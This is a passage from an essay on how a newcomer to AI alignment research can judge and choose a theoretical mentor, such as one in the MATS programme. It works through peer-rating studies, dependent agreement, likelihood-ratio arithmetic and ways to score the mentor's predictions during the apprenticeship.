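MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also took some of those between 5 and 7 to broaden the range of research, partly because it suspected that its advisers had biases. It accepted one person who came forward after the list should have been final, because they were very prominent in the field.

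MATS staff choose advisers, who choose mentors, who choose students, who often choose their own projects. MATS calls this a "chain of trust". Levy thought people extend trust this way from sources they already trust, and that the result depends on where they start. At MATS, it depends on which advisers the staff choose.

Theorists were a small part of the process. Fifteen applicants worked on what MATS calls agency, which includes the mathematical study of idealised agents, and six of them became mentors. Only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, the field closest to the example mentor's. Most reviewers of such a mentor would therefore have come from outside the specialty, with less stake in the framework but also less chance of finding a subtle mistake in it.

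One reader objected that MATS had published only aggregate figures about its advisers, such as how many work on a given subject. Those figures don help an outsider decide whether to trust the advisers' judgment, and without names nobody can be held accountable. MATS replied that it had promised not to name advisers without their consent, so that they could rate people honestly without fear of reprisals, as in anonymous peer review. The reader answered that anonymous review is a recent invention with a poor record, and suggested letting advisers choose whether to be named.

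MATS later named ten of the 12 advisers, and the other two asked not to be named. One is Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the critique of Wentworth's research programme. A newcomer can now read what the named advisers have published about theoretical work and check whether any of them has collaborated with the mentor, but still can't find out who rated the mentor or how highly.

The programme has grown since then. In summer 2025, MATS took 57 of 115 would-be mentors. According to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, about 100 mentors took part in summer 2026. The way MATS chooses mentors may also have changed. It has published a detailed analysis of how it chose that summer's students, but apparently nothing comparable for their mentors.

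Students don't always get the mentor they want. Of the 108 who accepted an offer for summer 2026, 40 got their first choice and 66 got one of their top three. It therefore makes sense to do quick checks on several mentors before ranking them, and to save slower checks, such as grading old claims, for a mentor who has made an offer.

A mentor's acceptance by a programme is also little evidence that they teach well. *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, a post by a former MATS participant, warns that programmes choose mentors far more for their research than for their mentoring, and recommends asking previous students. One commenter added that applicants overvalue status and should generally ignore it unless it comes from excellent research. This advice is sensible, but newcomers can follow it only if they can recognise excellent research.

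### What ratings by peers are worth

A high rating from other researchers is useful only if they can tell who is likely to be right. Burgman, McBride and colleagues tested this in *Expert Status and Performance* (2011) with 123 people from medicine, ecology and other life sciences, at six workshops in Australia and New Zealand.

The participants briefly described their training and experience to each other. They then privately rated everyone, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they expected that person to do on a test. The test had five to ten factual questions from their field, with numerical answers that the organisers could check. Participants answered alone, discussed their answers, and then answered again.

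The workshop participants agreed closely about who the experts were. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and the average ratings from their peers ranged from 0.68 to 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match. In two of the workshops, people had little information about each other except introductions of about a minute each.

Their ratings were much less closely related to accuracy. The correlation between a person's peer rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before the discussion, and from −0.47 to 0.12 after it. A negative correlation means that people with higher ratings made smaller errors. None of the correlations was statistically significant, and Burgman and colleagues concluded that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them.

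The evidence for some link between status and accuracy is slightly better than this suggests. One workshop of 20 people had a correlation of −0.441, and a correlation in a group that size has to be about 0.44 in size to be significant. After the discussion, five of the six correlations were negative. The average, weighted by workshop size, is about −0.18 in both rounds, so status would account for roughly 3 per cent of the variation in accuracy. A test of five to ten questions also measures accuracy only roughly, which would hide part of any real link. Peer ratings therefore seem to have some value as evidence, though not much.

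*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a later study of 76 people who answered questions about the Great Barrier Reef, found no clear difference in their performance by title, age or type of employer. It found some evidence that people with at least one publication were better calibrated, meaning that their confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

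Reviewers of alignment researchers have a different task. They judge research, which many of them have read, instead of predicting who will do well on a test. They may well be good at recognising careful mathematics. But the life scientists came from fields where people eventually find out who was right, while reviewers have had almost no such feedback on which theorists are right about future AI. There is therefore little reason to expect their ratings to be better on that question.

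Ratings of several qualities may also reflect one general impression. MATS (2026) analysed the marks that mentors gave students on four aspects of their performance and found that a single factor, overall quality, explained 60 to 70 per cent of the variation. MATS calls this a halo effect, in which a good overall impression raises every mark, although some students may have been good at everything. A newcomer who rates a mentor after one impressive conversation risks letting that impression raise every rating.

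The same analysis also identified a proxy that didn't work. Applicants with high scores on a programming test were more likely to be admitted, but across three cohorts the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS could discover this because it had those ratings to compare with the scores. Nobody has a comparable later measurement for theorists' claims about future AI.

### When agreement adds little

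Suppose five researchers recommend the mentor. If three of them learnt the framework as the mentor's students, the newcomer has much less evidence than five independent recommendations would provide.

Goldman shows why with an example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose X and Y both accept a claim. The likelihood ratio for their agreement is

[*P*(X accepts it if true) ÷ *P*(X accepts it if false)] × [*P*(Y accepts it if X does and it is true) ÷ *P*(Y accepts it if X does and it is false)].

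The second bracket is Y's contribution. If Y follows X blindly, Y will agree with X whether or not the claim is true, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The bracket also equals 1 if Y adopts X's opinions only 80 per cent of the time, provided that rate doesn't depend on whether the opinions are true.

Suppose Y has checked X's argument, and would agree 80 per cent of the time if the claim were true but 50 per cent if it were false. Y's agreement then multiplies the likelihood ratio by 1.6, so if X's opinion alone had a ratio of 2, the two together have a ratio of 3.2. Goldman thinks Y can contribute this way by gathering separate evidence, or by listening to X's reasons and looking for weaknesses X hadn't considered. A former student's support can therefore be evidence if the student has tried to find flaws in the mentor's arguments.

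Goldman also treats ratings and credentials as a kind of agreement, because the people who award them check that a candidate has mastered methods and facts they themselves accept. If a programme's advisers share the mentor's assumptions about AI, their high rating of the mentor partly reflects that agreement.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2006) objected that the principle behind Goldman's argument isn't true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. A dependent opinion could still be informative if the follower chose carefully whom to follow. Suppose a student studied six theorists closely before choosing this mentor, and now repeats everything the mentor says. If the student is a reasonable judge, they were more likely to choose this mentor if the mentor is good. Goldman's calculation leaves this out because it starts after the student has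 become a follower.

A student's choice of mentor counts once as evidence about the mentor in general, and doesn't add support each time the student repeats another of the mentor's opinions. The newcomer can ask former students which other mentors they considered and why they chose this one. If a student says this was the only offer they had, their choice doesn't provide even that much evidence.

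Coady gives a qualified defence of siding with the view that more experts hold, but also draws on economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people decide one after another, see the earlier decisions, and reasonably follow those instead of their own evidence. Suppose ten researchers each form a private impression of a framework, and each impression is right two times in three. The first two say publicly that they like it. The third has an unfavourable impression, but the three impressions together still favour the framework by 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1, so the third endorses it too. The other seven are in the same position, so they endorse it whatever their own impressions.

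The ten endorsements together have a likelihood ratio of only 4. If all ten people had reported favourable private impressions, the ratio would have been 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The newcomer should therefore ask people what they thought of the framework before they heard anyone else's opinion, even though some will misremember.

### Combining the evidence

The newcomer can combine the four proxies by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but must first decide which claim they are evidence for. In this example, the claim is that the framework's main results are accurate enough about the AI systems people are building to guide research. The numbers are invented for illustration. The newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 3, a probability of 25 per cent, and finds the following.

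| What the newcomer found | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| The mentor's old claims did somewhat better than a rival's | 1.5 |
| The mentor publicly withdrew a claim and explained why | 1.3 |
| The mentor answered or conceded most of a strong critic's objections | 1.5 |
| An engineer with no tie to the mentor relies on one of the results | 2 |

If the four findings are independent, the new odds are

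(1 ÷ 3) × 1.5 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.95,

which is a probability of about 66 per cent. Independent here means that, once we know whether the claim is true, one finding doesn't make any other more or less likely.

The first three findings could easily fail this test, because an articulate person would do well on all of them. Such a person words predictions so that they still sound right years later, explains a change of mind gracefully and answers critics well. If all three findings reflect articulateness, they should count only once, as 1.5. The odds are then

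(1 ÷ 3) × 1.5 × 2 = 1,

or 50 per cent. The engineer's result stays because a method doesn't work any better when its inventor writes well.

The proxies probably overlap in part, which would put the answer somewhere between 50 and 66 per cent. The newcomer can reduce the overlap by asking different people to assess different proxies. A friend could grade the old claims without knowing who made them, and a machine learning engineer could check the outside use without reading the mentor's essays. This removes the effect of the newcomer's own admiration, but the mentor's wording can still influence the friend, who should therefore give most weight to claims that contain a number or name a definite event.

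The starting odds matter at least as much as the overlap between the findings. Someone who began with odds of 1 to 9, or 10 per cent, would end up at 39 per cent if the findings were independent, and at 25 per cent if the first three were counted as one. Nobody has counted how many frameworks of this kind eventually described real systems, so the newcomer should try several starting odds and see whether the decision changes.

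One mistaken finding can also change the estimate substantially. If the engineer is a former student who would have used the result anyway, the ratio falls from 2 to 1 and the estimate from 50 to 33 per cent. An extra hour checking the engineer's background may therefore be more useful than a day deciding whether to give the mentor's replies a ratio of 1.5 or 1.4.

The table leaves out the mentor's reputation. The mentor's admirers have probably read the same essays and replies to critics, so a separate ratio for their admiration would mostly count this evidence twice.

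### What to rely on the mentor for

A 50 per cent chance that the framework describes real systems hardly affects whether the newcomer should rely on its proofs, which they can check or show to a mathematician. If a central proof has a gap that the mentor can't repair, the newcomer shouldn't rely on that proof, however promising the framework looks otherwise.

The newcomer can work on the framework without believing claims about its applicability. They can write "if training produces agents of this kind" in a paper instead of assuming that it does, and spend part of the year testing that condition on an existing model.

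Forecasts need a further step. Suppose the mentor puts the chance of a catastrophe from AI at 90 per cent. After thinking it through, the newcomer would say 40 per cent if the framework describes real systems and 10 per cent if it doesn't. With even odds on the framework, the newcomer's estimate should be

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 10% = 25%.

If the framework had a 66 per cent chance of being right instead of 50, the newcomer's estimate would rise only to about 30 per cent. Even complete confidence in the framework would raise it only to 40, because the mentor has also made judgments about politics, engineering and timing that don't follow from the theorems. To move much closer to 90, the newcomer would need a new argument or evidence that the mentor assigns probabilities well, and the mentor's record doesn't provide that evidence. It may therefore be worth working with a mentor without deferring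 to them on the probability of catastrophe.

The choice of problem depends on what the student gains if the framework fails. Suppose the mentor's project is worth 10 units to the student if the framework describes real systems and 3 if it doesn't, because the student will at least have learnt useful mathematics. A project elsewhere is worth 5 either way. If the framework has a 50 per cent chance of describing real systems, the mentor's project is worth 6.5 on average, which makes it the better choice. It remains so as long as that chance is above about 29 per cent.

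If the mentor's project would be worth nothing without the framework, the framework would need a better than 50 per cent chance of being right to justify joining the project. Before accepting, the newcomer should ask which of the project's results would interest someone who rejects the framework. A theorem in an established branch of mathematics might interest such a person, but a new definition that only the mentor's colleagues use probably wouldn't.

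Researchers disagree about how cautious a beginner should be. In the comments on *Picking Mentors For Research Programmes*, one person argued that beginners overvalue hard, ambitious projects and should choose easy ones that teach them a lot. Another thought that new graduate students at top computer science programmes tend not to be ambitious enough, though many early MATS students had been too ambitious. A project that might yield nothing is less risky for a student who already has publications.

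### Keeping score during the apprenticeship

Once the work starts, the student can build the missing track record by checking the mentor's predictions on small questions. Research constantly raises questions that resolve within weeks, such as whether a lemma holds as stated, whether a proof still works without the assumption that the agent remembers everything, or whether a small network trained in a particular way will show the predicted behaviour.

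Before anyone works on such a question, the student writes down its exact wording, a date and a way to settle it. The student then records their own probability and asks for the mentor's. If someone later has to change a lemma to make it true, the student scores the original version as false, because a good mathematician could otherwise rescue nearly every bad guess.

According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, students in its 12-week winter 2027 programme should expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. A student who asked two questions a week would have 20 answers after ten weeks.

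Suppose the mentor is 80 per cent confident in each of 20 calls. If this confidence is justified, about 16 should turn out right. The chance of getting 11 or fewer right is

sum over *k* = 0 to 11 of C(20, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(20 − *k*) ≈ 0.01,

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 calls are right. So a mentor with well-founded confidence would do this badly only about 1 per cent of the time. A mentor who is really right 55 per cent of the time would do so about 59 per cent of the time, which makes such a score strong evidence of overconfidence.

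Twenty calls are too few to reveal slight overconfidence. A mentor who says 80 per cent but is right 70 per cent of the time would still get 12 or more right in about 89 cases out of 100. The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent. If five lemmas all depend on one doubtful assumption, they may fail together, and the student should count them as closer to one call than five.

A mentor's confidence will usually vary from question to question. The student can then use the Brier score, which is the average of

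(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and somebody who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. In the example, the mentor would score 0.16 with 16 calls right. With 11 right, the score would be 0.31, so the mentor would have done better by saying 50 per cent every time.

The student's own estimates show how hard the questions were. If a beginner scores as well as the mentor, the questions were probably too easy to reveal much about either of them.

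A short test of a mentor's predictions may be more informative than the mentor's title. *SSC Journal Club* is a blog account of a study in which experts and undergraduates predicted how well people would perform a task under different incentives. It reports that a little knowledge of someone's forecasting ability "screened off" expert status, meaning that with this knowledge, the status no longer helped predict accuracy. But the short test in that study was also about incentives, so it closely resembled the predictions being judged.

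Questions about lemmas are not much like questions about future AI. A lemma concerns exactly defined objects, while the behaviour of a future AI depends on what companies build and how they train it. The mentor also gets quick feedback only on the lemmas, and Burgman and colleagues point out that experts may do poorly when feedback is weak or the situation is new.

A good score on lemmas is therefore a reason to trust the mentor's technical hunches, but only a slight reason to trust their view of the future. A bad score is more worrying, because someone who is overconfident even when mistakes come to light within weeks has probably not learnt to be more careful on questions where mistakes never come to light.

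The student can test something closer to the mentor's important claims by keeping a separate score for predictions about existing AI systems. For example, before anyone runs a test, the mentor might give a 75 per cent chance that a language model will behave as a theorem implies. The student would learn more about whether the framework applies to real systems from scoring ten such predictions than from scoring 50 about lemmas.

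### Safeguards while the score is still small

A useful score takes months to build up, and meanwhile the student will be absorbing the mentor's way of thinking. A second adviser from another framework can help, such as a machine learning researcher who rejects one of the mentor's main assumptions. This adviser could read the project plan at the start and talk to the student once a month. The student would do best to ask which step the adviser doubts most and what result would remove the doubt, since the answers would be much more useful than a general opinion of the mentor.

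Programme staff can't fully replace this person. Research managers at MATS meet most students every week and help them with research strategy, but they also work with the mentors, and much of their job is to keep projects moving.

A second adviser who knows the student's work well enough to write a reference also makes the student less dependent on the mentor's goodwill. A student needs the mentor's endorsement to stay at MATS for another six to 12 months. About 80 per cent of applicants in recent cohorts got the extension, so the risk of losing it over a disagreement may be small, but it might still make a cautious student keep quiet.

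Before the first long conversation with the mentor, the student should write down and date their own views on about ten questions, with probabilities and reasons. The questions could include whether the main theorem applies to language models, which open problem matters most, and how likely a catastrophe is. In Huang's simulation, scientists who gathered their own evidence for a while before listening to others ended up more accurate. The student can't always delay listening for long, but can at least record what they think beforehand.

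After six months, the student answers the same questions again. Suppose nine of the ten answers have moved towards the mentor's, and the student can justify three of these changes with an argument or result. The other six probably came from deference. They may still be improvements, but the student's agreement on them isn't further evidence that the mentor is right. When the next newcomer asks for a recommendation, the student should explain which agreements probably came from deference.

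The student should also set exit conditions before investing anything in the project. Each condition needs a date, something observable and an action. For the year-long apprenticeship in the example, the conditions might look like this.

| Date | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Week 6 | The mentor has missed half the weekly meetings | Ask for a co-mentor |
| Month 4 | There is no proof or counterexample for the first theorem, and the second adviser sees no promising route | Switch to a fallback project |
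| Month 6 | The mentor got 11 or fewer of 20 calls right at 80 per cent confidence | Stay, but stop using the mentor's probabilities unchecked |
| Month 9 | The student can't tell an outside engineer which real systems the results might describe | Don't extend the apprenticeship |

Only the last of these conditions is a reason to leave the mentor, because a mentor who forecasts poorly may still be excellent at teaching mathematics, and work on a theorem may stall without anyone being at fault.

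The dates should come before the student has to make the next commitment, such as applying for an extension or turning down another job. The second adviser should have a copy of the dates and conditions, because someone who has worked on a theorem for four months can nearly always find a reason to keep going. If the student has a good reason to change a condition, they should explain the change to the second adviser before the date, while neither of them knows whether the student will meet the original condition.
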